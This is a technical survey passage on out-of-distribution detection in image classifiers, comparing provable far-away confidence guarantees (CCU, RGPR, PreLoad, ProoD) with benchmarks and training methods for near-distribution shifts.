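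The ball bound applies to valid images, unlike a limit at infinity, and Meinke and Hein used it to show that testing a classifier on sampled inputs proves little. They took 200 images of uniform random pixels and found the largest ball around each in which CCU guarantees a confidence of at most 1.1 times that of a uniform prediction (11% for ten classes). Then they searched each ball for the valid image on which a given classifier was most confident, using 500 steps of gradient ascent from each of 50 random starting points.

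The table shows AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 test images from random noise and from the images the search found. A deep ensemble averages several separately trained networks. Outlier exposure trains for uniform confidence on natural images, here from 80 Million Tiny Images. ACET appears twice, once starting its worst-case search from noise and once from the same natural images.

| Classifier | Random noise | Worst case found in the balls |
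|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.968 | 0.000 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.966 | 0.000 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| ACET, trained on noise | 1.000 | 0.359 |
| ACET, trained on natural images | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CCU | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All six methods look excellent when tested only on random noise. But three of them give higher confidence to the worst image in every ball than to almost any real photograph. The most telling case is ACET trained on noise, because it scored perfectly on random noise and its training included a worst-case search. That search covered small changes to every pixel, whereas CCU's balls use a distance adapted to how photographs vary, and Meinke and Hein found little overlap between the two regions.

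One objection is that the balls are so big that the search sometimes finds images quite far from the original noise, and high confidence on those images might be more reasonable than it sounds. Meinke and Hein checked that no ball contained a training or test image, so the search could not have simply found one of those. ACET trained on natural images is a better argument against insisting on proofs, because it did almost as well as CCU on CIFAR-10 without a guarantee. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, though, the search still found an image on which ACET had higher confidence than on the median real image in 3% and 3.5% of the balls, respectively.

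CCU's perfect score for CIFAR-10 is also a measured result, and the proof guarantees an AUROC of only 0.947. CCU's confidence was below the 11% limit on 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the bound alone cannot separate those images from the noise.

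## The case that shifts close to the data matter more

Asymptotic guarantees do not cover an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar animal. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, include the sea lion but not the Galápagos fur seal. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that its best detector accepted 98% of photographs of this seal as belonging to known classes. It also accepted 84% of photographs of donuts, which the classifier confused with bagels. These cases support the view that evaluation and remedies should both focus on near shifts.

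The argument begins with what deployed systems encounter. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, consider it unrealistic to expect a training set to contain every category that matters to users. They warn that a self-driving car forced to give every object a known label could make unsafe decisions. Familiar objects also appear under changed conditions, and Zhang and colleagues describe such covariate shifts as prevalent in the real world. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) criticises the common practice of testing a classifier of cats, cars and birds on pictures of bedrooms and towers, and calls near classes more relevant to safety-critical systems. These papers support the premise mostly with examples, and none reports how often deployed systems meet each kind of input.

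The next premise is that inputs that clearly differ from the training data are easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues explain that digits, textures and scenery differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in low-level statistics as well as in meaning, so a detector has more differences to use. Vaze and colleagues found in 2021 that replacing dissimilar new classes with similar ones lowered AUROC on ImageNet by five to six percentage points, while increasing the number of new classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

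Distant shifts are not always easier to catch. In Hein and colleagues' 2018 results, house numbers were slightly harder to detect than CIFAR-100 objects. Object detectors also have to find an object before they can label it. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found that detectors mistake dissimilar unknown objects for known ones less often than similar ones, but have more trouble locating them. A car that misses a camel on the road is as dangerous as one that calls it a horse, and lowering the confidence of the label does not help if the system never detects the camel.

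If inputs far from the training data are easier to detect, tests built on them will overstate safety. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, surveyed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found CIFAR-10 in 87% of them, SVHN in 57% and MNIST in 56%. By 2022 the best detectors had an AUROC above 0.995 at telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN, and Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worried that such scores give a false impression of robustness. Outlier exposure, which trains a detector on example outliers, nearly saturated the standard benchmarks but struggled on larger ones. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, attribute much of its earlier success to overlap between the training outliers and the test sets.

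The same view suggests a different remedy, making the classifier more accurate on its own classes. Across network designs trained on ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues measured a correlation between accuracy and AUROC of 0.88 on similar new classes and 0.63 on dissimilar ones. Accuracy doesn't help with scaled inputs, because the ReLU theorem holds for both accurate and random networks. It is not a complete remedy for near shifts either. Zhang and colleagues later found that transformers with about 81% accuracy were not clearly better at detection than a ResNet-50 with 76%.

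### How benchmark builders decide what is near

The 2022 version of *OpenOOD* classed test sets as far if their style differed from that of the training data. For CIFAR-10, the near sets were CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and the far sets contained digits, textures and scenes. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, it classed pictures of clothing as near because Yang and colleagues judged their background style to be similar.

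Zhang and colleagues kept a similar rule for CIFAR but dropped it for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so diverse that it is unclear what would count as near. They used detectors' scores instead, labeling SSB-hard and NINCO near because detectors did badly on them. They labeled iNaturalist (plants), Textures, and OpenImage-O (varied photographs from the Open Images collection) far because detectors did better on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this split. Because the split makes near sets harder by definition, results on it can't show that nearness causes the difficulty.

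SSB-hard has its own selection rule, based on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. Vaze and colleagues took candidate classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. For each candidate, they added up the steps through the tree to each of the 1,000 training classes. They then sorted the candidates by this total to form a hard set and an easy set of 1,000 classes each.

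A candidate class can have a large total distance from the training classes even though it is very close to one of them. Suppose one candidate is 2 steps from a single training class and 16 steps from the other 999, for a total of 15,986. Another is 14 steps from all of them, for a total of 14,000. The rule ranks the second as nearer, although the first is much more likely to be mistaken for a training class. For birds, Vaze and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing classes on 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill, and looking for similarity to any single training class.

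Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts a system might encounter. For NINCO, they therefore picked 64 varied and challenging classes without using a distance measure, and checked all 5,879 images by hand.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, object that images from new sources, including NINCO's, can bring hidden covariate shifts that detectors exploit. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich barely changed the classifier's confidence (1.00 to 0.98), but the scores from two newer detectors fell by almost 40 percentile points relative to OOD images. To avoid this, they took all their images from ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection procedure with the training data. They removed the training classes and all their broader and narrower terms, then everything under "organism", because WordNet is inconsistent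 there and does not, for instance, list cattle under herbivore. After 20 hours of selecting classes by hand and a six-hour final check, 637 classes and 31,807 images remained.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also had to decide what counts as a new class. A network trained only to tell dogs from vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so a cat could be either a new class or an unusual example of a known one. They tried to exclude such cases by treating each training class as the broadest category that would still separate it from the others.

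Recalcati and colleagues faced the same problem with a scene classifier trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of places. The classifier labels an ImageNet photograph of an alp as "mountain", which most users would accept, so they count such classes as in-distribution. They counted 356 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as in-distribution when judging by hand, and 56, 90 or 140 when using WordNet similarity with three thresholds. WordNet misses many links between objects and scenes, such as the one between a bed and a bedroom.

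Mukhoti and colleagues separate how an image looks from what it shows. Near images look like the training data but show something else, while "shifted" images look different but keep their class. They trained a generative network to produce near images that are visually close to training images and on which several separately trained classifiers disagree. They measured visual closeness by comparing activations inside a pretrained network, and disagreement among $T$ classifiers by

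$$I(x) = H\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x)\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(p_t(x)\big),$$

where $p_t(x)$ holds the class probabilities from classifier $t$ and $H$ is entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one. If one of two classifiers is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", $I$ is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If both give each class a probability of one half, $I$ is zero, even though both are unsure. What counts as near therefore depends on which classifiers the builder trains.

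In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) measured the size of each shift independently of the detector under test. They passed every dataset through CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and computed four distances from its output. Two compare whole datasets, one measures the angle between an image and the nearest class average, and one compares images with text descriptions of the classes. A clustering algorithm then sorted the datasets into near, mid and far groups.

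These rules often place the same images differently:

| Test images | Training data | Placement | Different placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K | near (*OpenOOD*, 2022) | far (*OpenOOD v1.5*) |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | far (*OpenOOD v1.5*) | mid (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier) |
| Places365 | CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet | far for CIFAR-100 (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier) | mid for TinyImageNet (same rule) |
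| Galápagos fur seal | ImageNet-1K | a hard test class (NINCO) | excluded as an organism (*ImageNet-OOD*) |

The sharpest conflict is over LSUN-R, a set of resized scene photographs. Zhang and colleagues leave it out because resizing left artefacts that make detection trivial. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier classify it as near TinyImageNet by CLIP distance, so a test set can be near by that measure and still be very easy to detect.

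### Why the rules do not use distance between inputs

The benchmark rules use the meaning of labels, human judgement, detector scores or the outputs of other networks. None measures distance in input space, which is what the ReLU theorem is about. One reason, according to Mukhoti and colleagues, is that a single distance between images can hardly capture both how they look and what they show.

A rough calculation shows that pixel distance is a poor measure of how far an image is from the data. Suppose that CIFAR-10 pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and compare unrelated images across all 3,072 coordinates. The typical distance between two photographs is then $\sqrt{3072 \times 2 \times 0.25^2}$, or about 19.6. Uniform random pixels have a variance of 1/12, so a noise image is only slightly farther from a photograph, at about 21.2. A plain grey image is only 13.9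 away, so it is probably nearer to a photograph of a ship than most other photographs of ships are.

Near and far test sets differ in content but lie at roughly similar pixel distances from the training data, so switching from a near benchmark to a far one does not bring the inputs closer to the limit in the theorem.

### Known objects in "OOD" images

A more basic problem is that many test sets contain images of classes the network was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K. They ignored unclear cases and counted any other image as in-distribution if it showed an object from a training class, even in the background.

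| Test set | Images containing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. Others come from individual photographs, such as striped textures that turn out to be zebras. Such errors penalise better networks. In one picture of a flying fox, a strong transformer confidently recognised oranges in the background, which the test counted as a mistake. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success.

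To estimate the size of the distortion, suppose that a share $c$ of the "OOD" images show known classes and that a perfect detector scores them like any other ID image. It ranks the other OOD images correctly every time but does no better than chance on the images of known classes, so its AUROC is $1 - c/2$. That gives 0.79 for SSB-hard and 0.73 for SSB-easy. Vaze and colleagues measured 0.787 on SSB-easy with a ResNet-50, which is higher than the perfect detector's 0.73. This is probably because the network often failed to recognize known objects, and those failures counted as correct OOD detections.

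Contamination made detectors look worse than they were, while the complaint about easy tests is that they make detectors look better. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing known objects from their Species sample, the share of OOD images that a transformer accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points with plain confidence and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

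Contamination also affects the comparison between near and far shifts. It cannot explain why SSB-hard is harder than SSB-easy, because SSB-easy is more contaminated. But SSB-hard contains far more known objects than iNaturalist, and *OpenOOD v1.5* classes SSB-hard as near and iNaturalist as far. Labelling error probably accounts for part of the performance gap between them, although the benchmark uses only 980 of the 1,000 SSB-hard classes. NINCO is a better near set because its builders checked every image.

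NINCO and *ImageNet-OOD* were both responses to contamination, meaning in-distribution objects in OOD test images. Montoya and colleagues have since done the same cleaning for object detection. They found people and dining tables in standard "OOD" images for detectors trained on those classes, and removed those images before sorting the rest into near and far OOD.

A near test can also be meaningless if the network was trained on the kind of data the test counts as OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that labeled memos OOD although the network had trained on them. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, because it correctly scored memos as in-distribution. Retraining the network without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of training and test sets for signs of this error. The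 check flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair.

### Whether hard tests make easy ones unnecessary

A good score on near inputs, which are hard to detect, might imply a good score on far inputs, which are easier. Advocates of near tests can give this answer to defenders of asymptotic guarantees, who may argue that a system that fails on easy inputs cannot be trusted on hard ones. Mukhoti and colleagues found that models that did better on their near images also did better on conventional test sets. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that near and far scores on ImageNet rise together, though near scores rise more slowly.

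That pattern holds for photographs but not for simpler images. Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 "unit tests" from synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a broken or covered camera could produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Mahalanobis distance and two related methods were among the best on natural images, but each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With Mahalanobis distance, a pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, did well on NINCO but accepted every black, white and grey image, though the same network rejected them all when plain confidence was used instead.

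The reply is therefore wrong as a prediction, because this ConvNeXt detector fails on easy inputs but still does well on hard ones. It works much better as a standard for deployment, since a car may have to handle both a covered camera and an unfamiliar animal, and a near benchmark tests only for the animal.

But the reply supports testing on easy inputs more than it supports asymptotic guarantees. If black is represented by zeros, multiplying a black image by any number leaves it black, so a theorem about scaling does not apply to it. RGPR on the inputs adds no variance at the origin, which is a plain grey image if the pixel values are centred on mid-grey. To cover easy inputs, Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest reporting the number of failed unit tests, each of which uses 400 images, next to the NINCO score.

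## The case for treating both in one model

Some researchers want one classifier to handle both far-away inputs and realistic OOD images. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, set three requirements for such a model. Training must stay as simple as for an ordinary classifier, confidence must provably decrease far from the data, and the model must detect realistic OOD images well, such as CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

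Each earlier fix fails at least one of these standards. CCU needs a model of the data's density, and last-layer Laplace doesn't guarantee the ideal confidence. RGPR does guarantee it, but Rashid and colleagues call its performance on nearby OOD data "more of an afterthought". Agustinus Kristiadi co-wrote both their paper and the RGPR paper, so this is partly self-criticism. It is also a little harsh, since RGPR has an extended version meant for inputs near the data.

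Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) had already noted in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* that Bayesian networks have a guarantee at infinite distance but none for outliers close to the data, while networks trained on example outliers detect close ones well but have no guarantee far away. The main argument for combining the two approaches is that each has what the other lacks.

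### Training on outliers

The usual way to improve detection near the data is Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. It needs a set of auxiliary outliers $x'$ that does not overlap with the test data. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Big].$$

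The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled images. The second is smallest when the network gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$ on every outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.5$ for images and fine-tuned a trained network for 10 epochs (passes through the data).

The effect extends beyond the outliers used in training. A house-number classifier that had been trained with natural photographs as outliers also detected emojis and letters from street scenes as OOD. But the choice of outliers matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD images no better than before.

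The "None" class is a variant of the same idea. It adds one more logit to the network and gives every outlier the label $K+1$. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what both methods would learn if training reached the lowest possible loss. Let $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ be the probability that $x$ comes from the training distribution and not from the outliers. Let $p(k \mid x, \text{in})$ be the probability of class $k$ if it does. Outlier Exposure then produces

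$$p_k(x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\, p(k \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\big).$$

The None-class network instead gives class $k$ the probability $p(\text{in} \mid x)\, p(k \mid x, \text{in})$ and the extra class the remaining $1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)$. Both methods therefore learn a classifier and a discriminator between ID and OOD inputs.

A None class and Outlier Exposure can still rank images differently. Suppose one photograph has an even chance of being OOD but, if it is ID, a 90% chance of being a truck. Another is 90% likely to be ID, but even then its most likely class has a probability of only 0.4. The None-class probability is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the first looks more suspicious. With ten classes, Outlier Exposure gives them confidences of 0.50 and 0.37, so the second looks more suspicious because its confidence is lower.

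Outlier Exposure and CCU use the same mixture formula, but CCU computes $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ from Gaussian densities, whose behaviour far from the training data is known, while Outlier Exposure gets it from the ReLU network. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues consider only inputs inside the box of valid pixel values, and the usual auxiliary outliers lie there too. Nothing in training constrains the network outside the box, where the theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies.

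For a plain None class, the theorem implies that one of the $K+1$ classes wins as an input is scaled up, but that class can be "truck" as easily as "None". Rashid and colleagues tested this in 2024 with random pixels multiplied by 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the None-class network had an average FPR@95 of 20%, with an error bar of 20, over five training runs, which fits one run accepting all the noise and four rejecting all of it. On SVHN the average was 80%, which fits four runs accepting all the noise and one rejecting it.

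### PreLoad: an extra logit that grows with the square

PreLoad, the method of Rashid and colleagues, removes this element of chance by changing the None logit. Let $G(x)$ be the features that enter the last layer. The known classes keep their ordinary logits, $w_c^\top G(x) + b_c$. The extra class gets

$$z_{K+1}(x) = u^\top G(x)^2 + b_0,$$

where the square applies to each feature separately and every weight $u_j$ is positive. To keep the weights positive, the software stores a free number for each one and takes its exponential. Training works as for a plain None class, with 300,000 random images from the web as outliers. One can train the whole network from scratch, or start from a finished classifier, train only the new weights for 10 epochs and then fine-tune everything.

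Rashid and colleagues prove two results about this construction. They show in Theorem 4 that, for any kind of features, no known class's probability tends to 1 as an input is scaled up. A known logit grows at most in proportion to the size of the features, while the extra logit grows with the square of that size. If the features grow without limit, the extra logit eventually exceeds the others. If the features stay bounded, the amount by which any known logit can exceed the extra logit is also bounded.

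Completing the square gives the largest possible lead of class $c$:

$$M_c = \sum_j \frac{w_{cj}^2}{4u_j} + b_c - b_0$$

The probability of class $c$ therefore never exceeds $1/(1+e^{-M_c})$, on any input. This limit is weak, because a classifier that is 99% confident on some training images must have an $M_c$ of at least 4.6. Like the Laplace result, Theorem 4 allows confidence to settle just below 1.

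Theorem 6 is stronger but requires ReLU features. It states that for almost every input, the extra class eventually has the highest probability, and the proof shows that this probability tends to 1. In an outer region the features grow linearly in $\alpha$, so the extra logit grows like $\alpha^2$ and the others only like $\alpha$. For a far-away input, PreLoad therefore puts nearly all its probability on the input belonging to no known class, whereas RGPR and CCU spread theirs evenly over the known classes.

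The theorem assumes that no two features have the same row of slopes. This often fails for the outputs of a ReLU layer, because any two features that are zero throughout a region both have slopes of zero there. However, the proof only requires that at least one feature keeps growing. If none does, the extra logit stays constant and may never exceed the others. Layer normalisation also stops features from growing, so only Theorem 4 applies in that case.

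We can see both the effect and its limits by adding an extra class to the earlier two-class toy network, which has features $h_1 = \max(0,z)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,z-3)$. The extra class has the logit $0.02(h_1^2 + h_2^2) - 4$.

| Factor $\alpha$ | Input $z$ | Logit A | Logit B | Extra logit | Highest probability of A or B | Probability of extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3.9 | 0.73 | 0.005 |
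| 6 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.0002 |
| 12 | 24 | 21 | 12 | 16.3 | 0.99 | 0.009 |
| 15 | 30 | 27 | 15 | 28.6 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 48 | 45 | 24 | 82.6 | about 0 | about 1 |

Confidence in A still rises to 0.99 before the extra class becomes the most probable at about $z = 29$. When $z$ is negative, both features are off and the extra class is never the most probable. This is harmless here because A and B tie, but if logit A had an offset of 5, confidence in A would be 99% at every negative input.

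The square has a simple geometric meaning. Class $c$ beats the extra class only where

$$\sum_j u_j \left(G_j - \frac{w_{cj}}{2u_j}\right)^2 < M_c,$$

which is the inside of an ellipsoid in the space of features. With a plain None class, the boundary is flat, so the region that a known class wins can stretch to infinity. The squared term closes that region off.

The outliers determine where the boundary runs. Without them, nothing in the loss would keep the extra logit high anywhere, and training could lower the loss by shrinking the weights $u_j$ towards zero, which would make the ellipsoids enormous. In the toy network, with a weight of 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the extra logit would take over at about $z = 2{,}500$ instead of $z = 29$. Theorem 6 would still hold, but an unfamiliar photograph would lie well inside the ellipsoids.

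### ProoD: two proofs in one classifier

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) also tried to prove a guarantee near the data. Their method, ProoD, explicitly models the mixture that Outlier Exposure learns implicitly. A normal network supplies $p(k \mid x, \text{in})$, and a small separate ReLU network $g$ supplies $p(\text{in} \mid x) = 1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$.

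The far-away proof requires all the output weights of $g$ to be negative. The last hidden features come out of a ReLU, so they are never negative, and each active feature can only lower $g$. In an outer region, no feature can have a negative slope along the ray, because it would eventually drop below zero. If at least one feature grows, $g$ tends to minus infinity, $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ tends to 0 and every class probability tends to $1/K$. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which no feature grows, using tens of thousands of gradient steps for each of 100 directions, but $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ still fell to zero in all of them.

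The proof near the data covers small changes to an OOD image. For every image within 0.01 per pixel of a given one, confidence is at most

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K} \max_{x'} p(\text{in} \mid x').$$

With ten classes and a maximum of 0.2, for example, the bound is 0.28. To bound the maximum, ProoD passes a lower and an upper limit for each pixel through the layers of $g$, tracking the range each unit can take. Training lowers the resulting bound around the outliers. ProoD has to certify only the small discriminator. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, certified the whole classifier in this way, which required a fairly shallow network. Meinke and colleagues say that network reached only 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

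Meinke and colleagues describe the asymptotic guarantee as "different from and in addition to" the one for small changes. Neither guarantee ensures that the model will recognise a new class. The bound for small changes starts from a particular OOD image and is useful only if the discriminator already gives that image a low $p(\text{in} \mid x)$. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, ProoD could guarantee an AUROC of only 0.461 under such changes, which is below chance.

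### RGPR on hidden features

Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that RGPR has a "minimal effect" near the data when its added variance depends on the pixels alone. Increasing the scale of that variance, $\sigma^2$, would not help much with near shifts, because a bottle and a ship photographed in the same style have similar pixel values and so get similar amounts of added variance. Any scale large enough to make the network unsure about the bottle would also make it unsure about the ship.

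The extended version changes what counts as distance. Two images can have similar pixels but very different features inside a trained network, so it applies the cubic kernel to hidden layers as well:

1. Pass the input through the trained network once and record the features at each layer (for a ResNet, at the end of each residual block).
2. Standardise every feature with its mean and standard deviation over the training data.
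3. Compute the cubic variance for the input and for each layer, each with its own scale $\sigma_l^2$, and add them up.
4. Draw random numbers with this total variance and add them to the logits of each sample from the Bayesian network.

A feature three standard deviations from its mean now contributes 27 times as much variance as a feature one standard deviation away. The far-away theorem still holds because the input kernel remains part of the sum. However, the kernel measures distance from the average of all training images, not from the nearest class. An unfamiliar object whose features fall between those of several known classes may therefore lie close to this average and get less added variance than a typical training image.

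The scales determine how much each layer contributes, and Kristiadi and colleagues tuned them in two ways. The simpler method maximises the probability of the correct labels on 2,000 held-out images, but it tends to leave the network overconfident outside the training data. To address this, the other method adds the Outlier Exposure term, again with a weight of 0.5, though this can worsen calibration on ordinary images. The table shows the scales each method produced for CIFAR-10. The noise images were smoothed, and the photographs were ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

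| Tuning data | Input | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images only | 0.0036 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.0018 | 0.0028 |
| With noise images | 47.0 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0059 | 0.0019 |
| With natural photographs | 0.024 | 0.91 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0053 |

Adding noise images to the tuning data raised the input scale about 13,000-fold and changed the hidden layers comparatively little. Adding photographs mainly raised the scale of the first block, roughly 1,800-fold. The same pattern holds for SVHN and CIFAR-100, but not for MNIST. A likely explanation is that noise differs from photographs in its raw pixel values, so the input kernel can separate them, whereas photographs of other objects differ only in their features. The model can thus respond to near or far inputs, depending on the tuning data.

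### Whether the two parts depend on each other

The main doubt about these designs is that they may just combine two separate methods, one for far shifts and one for near shifts. PreLoad's theorems don't involve outliers and would hold with random positive weights. On the CIFAR datasets, a plain None class trained on the same outliers detects near shifts about as well as PreLoad. Rashid and colleagues don't report results for a squared logit trained without outliers, which would show whether the square alone helps near the data.

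ProoD tests this more directly. Meinke and colleagues trained the discriminator and an Outlier Exposure classifier separately, then combined them without further training. The combined model's detection of unmodified OOD images was almost identical to that of Outlier Exposure alone, and the far-away guarantee also held. They also note that CCU had improved on Outlier Exposure only for data very far from the training distribution.

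*Being a Bit Frequentist* combines Bayesian neural networks with training on outliers. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig tried four ways of doing this. In one, they copied each outlier $K$ times and gave each copy a different class label, which reproduces the Outlier Exposure loss. Another, which added a None class for outliers, worked best. In a two-dimensional example, a network trained with Outlier Exposure alone was well calibrated near the data but overconfident far away, and the Bayesian versions were less overconfident there.

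Some recent methods also target near and far inputs together, but they use "far" in a different sense. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) changes the training loss and reports better detection of both CIFAR-100 and SVHN by CIFAR-10 classifiers. But SVHN is only a far shift, and the theorem about scaled inputs still applies to a ReLU network trained with a new loss. *COMBOOD* (2026) scores an image by two distances in feature space: Mahalanobis distance, which works well for far inputs, and distance to the nearest neighbours, which is meant to help with near ones. Both distances grow if the features grow without limit, so such a detector may well reject scaled inputs, even though the underlying classifier stays overconfident.

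Independence is useful in practice because it lets an engineer add a far-away guarantee to a detector that already works near the data. But the theorem is then no evidence of good near detection, which weakens the case for judging the combination as a whole. The parts are most closely connected in PreLoad, where the same weights $u_j$ determine both where the extra class takes over far away and how tightly the ellipsoids fit around the training data.

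## Where the guarantees begin to apply and whether real inputs go there

Last-layer Laplace, RGPR, CCU and PreLoad each come with a theorem about inputs far from the training data. Such a theorem can be true even if confidence stays high at every distance real inputs reach. Its practical value therefore depends on how far out it takes effect and how far out real inputs lie.

### A guarantee that takes effect late

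Suppose we scale an input by a factor $a$, and a two-class Bayesian network then has a logit gap with mean $2a$ and variance $a^2$, as can happen in an outer region. The probit formula gives

$$z = \frac{2a}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} a^2}}.$$

As $a$ grows, $z$ approaches 3.19, so confidence tends to about 0.96. Adding $0.01a^3$ to the variance, as RGPR would, makes $z$ shrink like $1/\sqrt{a}$ for large $a$, so confidence tends to 0.5.

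| Factor $a$ | Confidence, variance $a^2$ | Confidence, variance $a^2 + 0.01a^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The guarantee holds, but confidence rises before it falls. It peaks at 0.953 near $a = 8$, returns to its starting value only at about $a = 256$, and drops below 0.55 at about $a = 25{,}000$. If the cubic term is $ca^3$, setting the derivative of $z$ to zero puts the peak at $a = (16/\pi c)^{1/3}$. This location doesn't depend on the slope of the mean or the quadratic variance. Making $c$ 1,000 times smaller moves the peak ten times further out.

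Real networks can do better than this example. In 2020, Kristiadi and colleagues scaled 1,000 test images from each of four datasets. With RGPR, confidence levelled off at a fairly small scaling factor, and RGPR barely changed confidence on the unscaled images.

### What each theorem covers

| Result | Inputs covered | Conclusion | Gives a distance? | Approximations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU overconfidence | almost every ray from the origin | confidence tends to 1 | no | none |
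| Last-layer Laplace | every ray, two classes only | confidence settles below 1 | no | probit |
| RGPR | every ray | confidence tends to $1/K$ | no | linearisation and probit |
| CCU | any growing distance from the training data | confidence tends to $1/K$ | yes | none |
| PreLoad with ReLU features | almost every ray | the extra class wins | no | none |

A limit along each ray doesn't imply a single distance that works for all rays. In the ReLU theorem, suppose the leading logit's slope along a ray exceeds the next one's by $\delta$. Ignoring offsets, the input must then be scaled by a factor of $9/\delta$ for the leading logit to be ahead by 9. In directions close to a tie, $\delta$ is close to zero, so the required factor has no upper limit.

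The choice of direction also matters in experiments. The usual test scales up noise images whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1. Two such images typically point only about 41 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in a space with this many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so scaled noise covers a fairly narrow cone of directions. In 2024, Rashid and colleagues also moved noise images 10,000 units in random directions. With the threshold set to accept 95% of MNIST digits, a plain None-class network accepted none of the scaled noise but 99.9% of the noise moved in random directions. PreLoad accepted none of either, which is consistent with its theorem.

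RGPR's confidence tends to $1/K$ along any path that leads away from the origin, which is a stronger guarantee than in its theorem. This is because, at distance $r$ from the origin, the kernel on an input with $N$ coordinates adds a variance of at least $\sigma^2 r^3 / (3N^{1.5})$ in every direction, while the logits grow at most linearly with $r$. One could calculate a distance at which confidence is sure to be close to $1/K$, but for images it may be very large. Two valid CIFAR-10 images are at most about 55 apart, but with their 3,072 coordinates, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and logits that grow by at most 1 per unit of distance, $r$ must reach about 1.3 million before the bound keeps every adjusted logit below 1.

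The approximations are less of a problem than the lack of a stated distance at which the guarantees begin to apply. For any weights we draw, a Bayesian ReLU network's logits grow at most in proportion to the scaling factor $\alpha$, while RGPR's random terms grow like $\alpha^{1.5}$. When $\alpha$ is large enough, the random terms alone determine which class has the largest logit. These terms have the same distribution for every class, so each is predicted with probability $1/K$. This argument uses neither linearisation nor the probit formula.

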